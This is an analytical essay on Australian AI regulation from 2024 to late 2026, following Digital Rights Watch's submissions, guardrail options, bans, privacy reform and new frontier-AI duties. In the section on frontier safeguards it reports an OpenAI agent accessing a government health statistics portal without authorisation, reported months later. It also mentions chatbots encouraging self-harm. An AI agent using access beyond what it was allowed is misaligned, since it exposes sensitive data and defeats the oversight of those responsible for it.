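Digital Rights Watch replied to the proposal on 7 October 2024 and reprinted its answer the following month as an appendix to its *Review of AI and Australian Consumer Law 2024*. It welcomed the guardrails as part of a shift towards "meaningfully grappling with risks". It also asked for a definition of AI that included simpler automated decision-making. That definition would cover a scheme like Robodebt, which some of its May recommendations would not have covered.

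The group's main objection was that the department had written the duties before deciding what would happen to anyone who broke them. Without enforcement, it said, the guardrails would be statements that executives are "encouraged to think about, but not much else". Taken literally, this is unfair, because the department was proposing legal duties and had said that the choice of option would affect how they were enforced. But the group had good reason to object to the order of work. The Proposals Paper gave no figure for a fine, whereas the top fines under the EU's Act are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. How seriously companies take a duty will depend on the penalty for breaking it, so it was hard to judge how strong the Australian guardrails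 would be.

Digital Rights Watch also wanted an early assessment of whether "certain tools should be developed and deployed at all", even if they could pass every guardrail. The department had come closer to this than the group acknowledged. In its notes on risk management, it said an organisation might find risks so severe that it should reconsider deployment, and it asked in a consultation question which uses to ban. But outside any bans, the organisation that wanted to use the system would assess its own plan. CHOICE made the more practical suggestion that organisations should have to consider suspending or ending a high-risk system, and justify continuing it.

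Digital Rights Watch thought Option 1 was at risk of being "functionally equivalent to inaction", because amending so many laws would be slow and politically contested. Privacy reform supports this view. A 2022 review made 116 recommendations for changing a single Act, and the bill the government introduced in September 2024 covered only a first batch, with no timetable for dozens of others. The group generally supported Option 3, an AI Act, with a regulator that could demand information, intervene in how developers applied the guardrails, and act as a clearing house for complaints. An AI Act could also be slow and contested, but the group did not compare the two options.

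### The proposed bans

The group said a human rights approach led to the "inevitable conclusion" that Australia must ban certain kinds of AI. It gave five examples that mostly don't follow the EU's lead, although it described them as doing so.

| Ban that Digital Rights Watch proposed | Treatment under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| Uses that pose a high risk to human rights, "such as in healthcare, education, and policing" | Mostly allowed, with duties for high-risk systems. The Act bans a few, such as most emotion recognition in schools and predicting crime from profiling alone |
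| Systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit vulnerable people | Banned if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to |
| Systems that infer sensitive characteristics, such as political opinions or sexual orientation | Banned if they infer these from biometric data |
| Real-time facial recognition in public places | Banned for law enforcement, with exceptions |
| The weaponisation of AI | Not banned. The Act excludes military systems |

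The entry on health care, education and policing matters most. It repeats a problem from May, when the group treated the EU's high-risk list as a starting point for uses to ban or heavily restrict. The summary of that list attached to the department's paper includes evaluating students' learning, deciding who is eligible for public health services, and assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The EU allows all of these if organisations meet the requirements of its AI Act.

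Digital Rights Watch may have meant to ban only the uses that threaten rights most, but then it needed to name them. The department wrote the guardrails for high-risk systems, so the ban, if read literally, would also leave few systems for them to cover.

Digital Rights Watch's proposed ban on inferring sensitive characteristics goes further than the EU's, and for a better reason. It would cover a company that guesses people's politics from what they read online, which the EU's ban would not. The group had raised concerns about Facebook making this kind of prediction in 2023.

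The list also omits two EU bans that the group had reason to want. One is on social scoring, which it had cited in 2023, and the other is on scraping facial images to build recognition databases, as Clearview AI did. Farthing and colleagues proposed, instead of a fixed list, letting a minister prohibit any system that unjustifiably restricted human rights. This could deal with new systems faster than amending an Act, but only if the minister were willing to use the power.

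### An illustration: face scanning at a railway station

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a rail company wants to use cameras at a busy station to compare every passenger's face in real time with a watchlist of 500 people it has banned from its trains. The cameras scan 50,000 people a day, and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000.

This would very probably be high-risk, because a false match could stop someone from travelling and the error rate may differ by race. The rail company and its software supplier would begin by publishing their accountability processes and assessing the risks, such as a guard detaining the wrong person. The supplier would document where its training photographs came from, and the company would secure the watchlist. The supplier would also test the software's accuracy on different social groups, which the department specifically mentioned for facial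 recognition. Both companies would monitor its performance after launch.

A trained employee would check each alert before anyone approached a passenger. Signs would tell people about the scanning, and anyone wrongly stopped would have a way to complain. The supplier would explain the software's limits to the rail company, and the rail company would report failures to the supplier. Both would keep records, and the supplier would complete a conformity assessment before launch, possibly through a self-assessment.

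Even if all this works well and cuts false alerts from 50 a day to five, the cameras would still scan 50,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people who have done nothing wrong, and completing the ten guardrails would not prevent that. Under Digital Rights Watch's test, the project would not start, because the group's list of bans includes real-time facial recognition in public places, however accurate the software.

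The group's test protects the other passengers, but a human rights approach doesn't necessarily require a total ban. Human rights law often permits an interference with privacy if it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, and the department included that idea in its human rights principle. The rail company's plan might well fail that standard, since it would scan everybody to find a few banned passengers. A search for an abducted child might meet it, and the EU's Act has an exception for such cases.

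Other bodies proposed different limits on facial recognition. In *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024), the Australian Human Rights Commission called for a moratorium on its use in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, or where there was a high risk to human rights, until specific legislation was in place. CHOICE listed "facial recognition technology" as a whole among the uses to prohibit, which, read literally, would include unlocking a phone.

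### One regulator or several

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, supported the guardrails but preferred Option 2. It warned that a separate AI regulator could duplicate the work of existing ones. The guardrail on data, for instance, involves privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure law, and the Privacy Act already requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. A new body would need expertise in all these areas, and the public might not know where to complain. The OAIC suggested considering an AI regulator later, once existing regulators better understood the gaps.

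The overlap is real, but the department's Option 3 partly addressed it by letting equally strong sector laws take precedence. Either Digital Rights Watch's clearing house or the digital ombudsman proposed by CHOICE would reduce the confusion by giving people a single place to complain. The OAIC, which had called itself "in many ways the default regulator of AI", also had an interest in the outcome. It suggested strengthening the underlying laws before adding a way to enforce the guardrails, whereas Digital Rights Watch wanted the consequences settled first. Judging by privacy reform, the OAIC's approach could have left the guardrails unenforced for years.

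Option 2 would also be hard to apply to developers, because many existing laws place duties on the organisation that uses an AI system. The OAIC can act when a developer mishandles personal information, but it has no general power to make developers test their models before selling them. This gap is probably the best argument for Option 3.

AIIA also chose Option 2, but wanted a much lighter version, with broad principles instead of "explicit legislation" and technical standards for the detail. It called Option 3 heavy-handed and argued that prescriptive rules would soon be out of date. As one example, it said the EU's definition of AI could cover the auto-sum function in Excel. This example is weak because the definition covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and a sum follows a fixed rule. The EU's computing threshold for powerful models is a better example, though the European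 Commission can update it.

AIIA also opposed compulsory outside audits, because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards. That was a real obstacle in 2024, but if companies rated their own risk, followed broad principles and checked their own compliance, the system would closely resemble the voluntary arrangements the government had already found insufficient. The public seemed to want more oversight. In a CHOICE survey of 1,058 households in early 2024, 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release.

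Like Digital Rights Watch, the Australian Human Rights Commission and CHOICE supported Option 3, as did the communications consumer body ACCAN in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The think tank Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) recommended an AI Commissioner under a new AI Act, and CHOICE also wanted a commissioner.

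Farthing and colleagues thought either Option 2 or Option 3 could work if carefully drafted. They also proposed a "piggy-back" provision, which would let people with another legal claim add a breach of the guardrails to it. The Australian Human Rights Commission cautioned that an AI Act would not fix everything or solve the most pressing problems in time, and it wanted other law reform to continue alongside the Act. Its caution weakens the argument that Option 3 is needed because the problems are urgent.

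### The consumer-law submission

The guardrails would not have covered many everyday products. Digital Rights Watch tried to address that gap in its 24 November 2024 response to the Treasury's review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law. The group considered the law robust, but buyers can only use it if they notice a fault. "Consumers understand there is a problem when a toaster doesn't toast", it wrote, whereas few people can tell whether an algorithm is working properly.

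The group proposed a new legal category of "digital goods". The Consumer Law has different guarantees for goods and services, but some products resemble both. A robot vacuum cleaner is a good, but its manufacturer provides something more like a service when it keeps changing the software over the internet, and may switch it off. Digital goods would carry guarantees from both sets: acceptable quality, fitness for purpose, and due care and skill. They would also have to work with other products as expected and receive software and security updates for at least three years. The group did not define the category precisely. Cars, televisions and many kitchen appliances now contain software, so the definition would determine how much of the retail economy these duties covered.

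Digital Rights Watch also asked the Treasury to consider extending liability for unsafe goods to psychological injury, such as harm from a chatbot that encourages a user to hurt themselves. An injured person normally has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but with AI much of the evidence is inside a system that only the manufacturer can examine. To ease the burden of proof, the group suggested presuming causation, "as per the AI Liability Directive in the European Union". In October it had urged the government to consider the same directive as a route to compensation.

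That directive was only a European Commission proposal from September 2022. It would have let a court presume the link between a company's fault and an AI system's output, once the claimant had shown the fault and made the link reasonably likely. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

A similar presumption survives in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. AIIA had cited a business group's view that this effectively reverses the burden of proof for complex products, but that goes too far. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a rule like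 it could help the family of someone whom a chatbot had encouraged to self-harm. But discrimination, one of the harms Digital Rights Watch has stressed since 2023, isn't enough on its own for a claim under the directive.

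## From dropped guardrails to mandatory safeguards for frontier AI, 2025 to 2026

The government had still not turned the guardrails into a bill in August 2025, when the Productivity Commission, its economic adviser, recommended pausing work on them. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), which made the recommendation, was the interim report of an inquiry that the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had requested in December 2024. Chalmers wanted the Commission to recommend reforms that would raise productivity and, where possible, to show how the benefits would be distributed among households.

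### The economic case for a pause

The Commission estimated that AI would probably raise Australia's multifactor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by more than 2.3% over ten years. It calculated that this would mean about 4.3% growth in labour productivity and A$116 billion in extra economic activity, but stressed that the estimates were uncertain.

The Commission's legal argument was that most harms from AI are familiar ones. A shop that misleads customers through a chatbot breaks the same law as one that misleads them through a brochure. The Commission wanted regulators to review their existing rules for gaps. It wanted the government to fill those gaps with technology-neutral law where possible, meaning rules that apply to conduct whatever tool is used, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort. The guardrails would apply only to harms that neither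 method could handle, and the government would stop work on them until regulators had finished their reviews.

This order of work makes some sense. A bank that already answers to several regulators may gain little from ten more duties that partly repeat the old ones, and a review would show where they overlap. But the A$116 billion is an estimate of what AI may add to the economy, and it doesn't measure how much the guardrails would reduce that gain. A 1% reduction would be a loss of A$1.16 billion, which the government would have to weigh against the harm the guardrails prevented. A 10% reduction would make the case for waiting much stronger, and the estimate is consistent with either. The pause could also have been long, since the government was still working through a 2022 review of the Privacy Act.

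### Digital Rights Watch's reply

Digital Rights Watch first responded with *Productivity Commission promotes big tech’s regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians* (2025), which accused the Commission of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype". The group argued that American technology corporations would gain at the expense of ordinary Australians. Asking who would benefit was fair, given what Chalmers had requested, but the group did not estimate how the gains would be divided.

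Digital Rights Watch made a fuller case in September, in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission regarding Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025). In its best argument, the group accepted the Commission's goal of higher productivity and argued that people who distrust AI are less likely to use it, so regulation that earns their trust could increase adoption. It cited surveys in which 64% of Australians wanted stronger AI regulation and 83% said they would trust AI systems more readily with assurances in place. The Commission had already accepted that reliable regulation can promote trust. However, the surveys don't show which kind of regulation would work. Better enforcement of existing law is also an assurance, and survey answers only roughly predict what people will use.

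The group was less convincing on the gaps in existing law. It listed features it considered unique to AI, including training data, the use of AI models to train other models, and decisions based on probability, and concluded that gaps must exist. The Commission, however, wanted regulators to identify the gaps one by one. The privacy regulator's lack of power to make developers test their models, raised in the 2024 debate, would have been a better example.

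Digital Rights Watch also asked for public transparency about models, algorithms and training data, so that outsiders could audit companies for discrimination and copyright infringement. Audits require access to all three, but that access may not need to be public. The group's proposed regulator could inspect them confidentially, which would serve much the same purpose with less risk to trade secrets and security.

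The submission repeated the five bans from October 2024 almost word for word. It also recommended a moratorium on high-risk uses of AI while the government reviewed existing law. A moratorium would have been far stricter than the guardrails. If "high-risk" meant what it did in the department's paper, employers would have had to stop using AI to screen CVs. The group probably meant a narrower set of uses, but it did not define one.

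### Privacy and copyright in the same inquiry

The Commission had also proposed an "alternative compliance pathway", which would let a business meet its privacy obligations in a different way from the one set out in the Privacy Act. Digital Rights Watch objected that the Act was already too weak, and that AI companies would never accept an alternative that protected people equally well. It called it "reckless" to combine the pathway with a "safe harbour", or legal protection for businesses that followed it.

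The privacy regulator, the OAIC, also opposed the pathway, warning that it would undermine effective regulation and leave businesses less certain of their duties. But the OAIC supported a gap analysis to determine whether AI needed additional rules, whereas Digital Rights Watch thought Australia couldn't wait for one.

The Commission's draft recommendations also opposed a right to erasure, which would let people require a company to delete their information. The Commission was concerned about the burden on business. Digital Rights Watch replied that consent means little if a person can't withdraw it. This is persuasive where a company relies on consent, but the group went too far in writing that companies must obtain consent whenever they require people's data. The Privacy Act generally requires consent to collect sensitive information, such as health records, and lets organisations collect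 much other personal information if they reasonably need it. The case for erasure therefore also needs to show that people should sometimes be able to have information deleted even when a company collected it lawfully without asking them.

The group, along with many artists and publishers, had more immediate success on copyright. The Commission had raised the possibility of an exception that would let AI developers copy protected works for training without permission, but the government ruled that out in October 2025.

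### The National AI Plan

On 2 December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails. The government argued that Australia's laws were already strong and largely technology-neutral, and that the regulators who understood each sector were best placed to apply them to AI. It would step in where those laws proved inadequate. A week earlier, ministers had announced the Australian AI Safety Institute. According to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the institute would evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks.

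So the government was proposing to address AI risks before something went wrong. Existing penalties can deter harmful conduct, and an institute that tests new models may detect problems early. An overseas developer deciding where to invest would also have one fewer set of rules to learn.

Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) welcomed the Plan's ambitions for privacy reform, stronger regulators and worker involvement, but said they lacked concrete commitments. Tom Sulston, the group's head of policy, called a "wait-and-see approach" insufficient because AI was already causing harm. The group cited biased systems in health care, chatbots that promote suicide or encourage delusions, sexual deepfakes, and disinformation.

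The government's record on these examples is mixed. Parliament had already made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, which shows that a targeted law can address a clearly defined harm without an AI Act. Biased medical software is harder to address this way, because a patient may never learn that the software performs worse for people like them. Parliament had changed few laws since January 2024, when the government accepted that the existing ones were inadequate. An institute without enforcement powers could not make a company fix a dangerous model, even if it found one.

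The Senate committee's main recommendation was a dedicated law for high-risk AI. In the Plan, the government chose to rely on existing law instead, more than three months before it completed its reply to the committee in March 2026.

### New standards for data centres

In a speech at the University of Sydney in July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI and an Office of AI in his own department to draft them. The Australian Computer Society's news report *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant pivot. The "Australian Standards for AI" would be law, unlike the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024. The Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests* said legislation was expected early in 2027.

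At first the standards mostly concerned infrastructure. Large data centres would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply
- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid
- cut their power use when the grid needed it
- use water as efficiently as possible

The government also said that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. None of this would affect how an employer or a welfare agency uses AI to make decisions.

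Later that month, several ministers published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. They promised a digital duty of care that would oblige AI companies to design for safety and address potential harm in advance. They also planned to reform privacy, create a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, and consider whether consumer law should deal with retailers that use surveillance to set prices. The duty of care is similar in aim to what Digital Rights Watch had wanted since 2023, because it would apply before anyone suffered harm. Its effect will depend on which companies and harms the legislation covers.

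The government consulted on the national standards in September. That month, Digital Rights Watch made a submission to a Senate committee examining how well existing rules managed the growth of data centres and their effects on communities, water and energy. *Submission to Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres Inquiry* (2026) focused on data centres, not the AI systems that run inside them. The group criticised the industry's "unprofitable capital-led growth", its extraction of data, and the likely distribution of its costs and benefits.

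This continued the group's 2025 argument about who gains from AI. The July standards partly address the concern about cost, since households would not have to pay for a data centre's grid connection through their power bills. They do less about data extraction, which can happen just as easily in an efficient data centre.

### The draft privacy reforms

The government addressed data more directly on 31 August 2026, when it released a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. The Australian Government's *Modernising Australia’s privacy laws for the digital age* (2026) listed a right to erasure and a "fair and reasonable" test for how companies handle personal information among the main changes. On erasure, the government sided with Digital Rights Watch against the Commission's draft recommendation.

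The new test would replace a set of more complicated obligations. *Federal government presents proposed updates to privacy laws* (So, 2026) explained that it would stop companies from collecting more information than they need or using it in ways people would not expect. If a fitness app sold its users' heart-rate records to a company that trains insurance models, for example, the app's owner could not justify the sale merely by citing a vague line in its terms, because few users would expect it. The group had tried to restrict this kind of secondary use since 2023.

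The Attorney-General's Department also proposed updating the definitions of personal information, de-identified information and consent. Digital Rights Watch had asked for changes to the first two in 2023.

The right to erasure is narrower than the group wanted. It would apply to major digital platforms such as social media and search services, so a person might be able to delete a social media profile but not records held by a smaller data broker. It is also hard to remove a person's information from a model already trained on it. Developers can delete the original record, but may have to retrain the model to remove its influence.

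Public consultation closed on 18 September. According to Thomsons' *A further stage of privacy reform*, the government hoped to pass the reforms by December 2026, which left very little time for a bill that would affect almost every part of the Privacy Act.

### Mandatory safeguards for frontier AI

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a safety regulator and mandatory duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent accessed a government health statistics portal without authorisation in June. OpenAI did not report the access to the government until September.

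Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* noted that they would also have to assess risks and keep publishing information about their safety frameworks. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned after the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

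The ACTU, the national trade union body, noted in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* that the protections would form part of the AI standards legislation, which is scheduled for early 2027. As in 2024, the government had not yet said how large the fines would be.

The case for relying on existing law looked weaker after the breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had broken an Australian law. Albanese argued that the law needed to get ahead of fast-changing technology or, in some cases, catch up with it. His argument is close to Digital Rights Watch's complaint about waiting for harm, but the government reached that view only after an incident.

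Yet the new safeguards address a different problem from most of those Digital Rights Watch had described. Like the guardrails proposed in 2024, they cover risk management, security, testing and outside assessment. Their assessment requirements are stronger, because the 2024 proposal might have let developers certify themselves. But they apply to only a small number of developers, while the guardrails would also have bound organisations that use high-risk AI. If a bank refuses loans unfairly using a small specialised model, the frontier rules will not cover it. Even if the bank uses a frontier model, an independent evaluator would probably look for security flaws and dangerous capabilities, and might never see the bank's decisions.

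The episode also does not support the group's warning that talk of extreme risks distracts from present harms. The breach was a present harm caused by a frontier model, and it led to mandatory rules within months, which three years of evidence about bias and surveillance had not done. One explanation is that the government was the victim.

The EU's AI Act already places similar duties on developers of the most powerful models, so Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia a "first mover". Enforcement may be easier than it was against Clearview AI, the face-search company that Australia's privacy regulator eventually stopped pursuing. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), so it has more to lose than a company with no business in the country. But the government wants that investment,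 and the regulator may come under pressure not to discourage it.

### The duty to disclose automated decisions

A smaller reform, which Parliament passed in 2024, takes effect on 10 December 2026. The Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. Wotton Kearney's *Australian Privacy Act Reforms* (2026) describes the duty as covering decisions that significantly affect people's rights and interests. It applies where a computer program uses personal information to make such a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it. The policy must state:

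- the kinds of personal information the program uses
- the kinds of decisions the program makes by itself
- the kinds of decisions to which it substantially and directly contributes

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to reject some job applicants before a manager sees them. From 10 December, the chain will have to state in its privacy policy that software makes such decisions using information such as employment history. Applicants who read the policy will learn that software may have rejected them, but if the reason was a two-year gap in their work history, the chain won't have to tell them. The new duty also won't give applicants a right to opt out or to have a person review the decision.

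The duty therefore provides only part of one of the three rights the group sought in 2023, the right to an explanation. The explanation is general, and people will see it only if they find and read a privacy policy. The duty does have a sensible threshold, which the group's own proposal lacked, and it covers simple programs as well as AI. An agency running a scheme like Robodebt would have to disclose it. Disclosure would not have corrected the false debts, but agencies will now have to find out which of their decisions they have automated.

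The 2024 law also gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy without proving financial loss, which partly resembles the remedy for "indignity" that Digital Rights Watch had proposed. However, they must show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, so the right will rarely help people treated unfairly by a carelessly designed system.

### The group's demands in December 2026

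| Demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act for the whole economy | Not adopted. The government plans narrower legislation in early 2027 on data centres, AI training and frontier AI |
| AI regulator | Announced for frontier AI companies, but Parliament has not yet legislated for it |
| Bans on certain uses | None of the group's five bans is among the Australian Government's AI safety priorities, though it is working to ban "nudify" apps |
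| Human Rights Act | Absent from the same priorities |
| Privacy reform | First batch passed in 2024. The Australian Government published a draft of the second in August 2026 |
| Rights over automated decisions | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December, with a framework for federal agencies in development. The disclosure duty includes no right to opt out, get a review or receive an individual explanation |
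| Redress | A right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but no general right to compensation for unfair treatment by AI |
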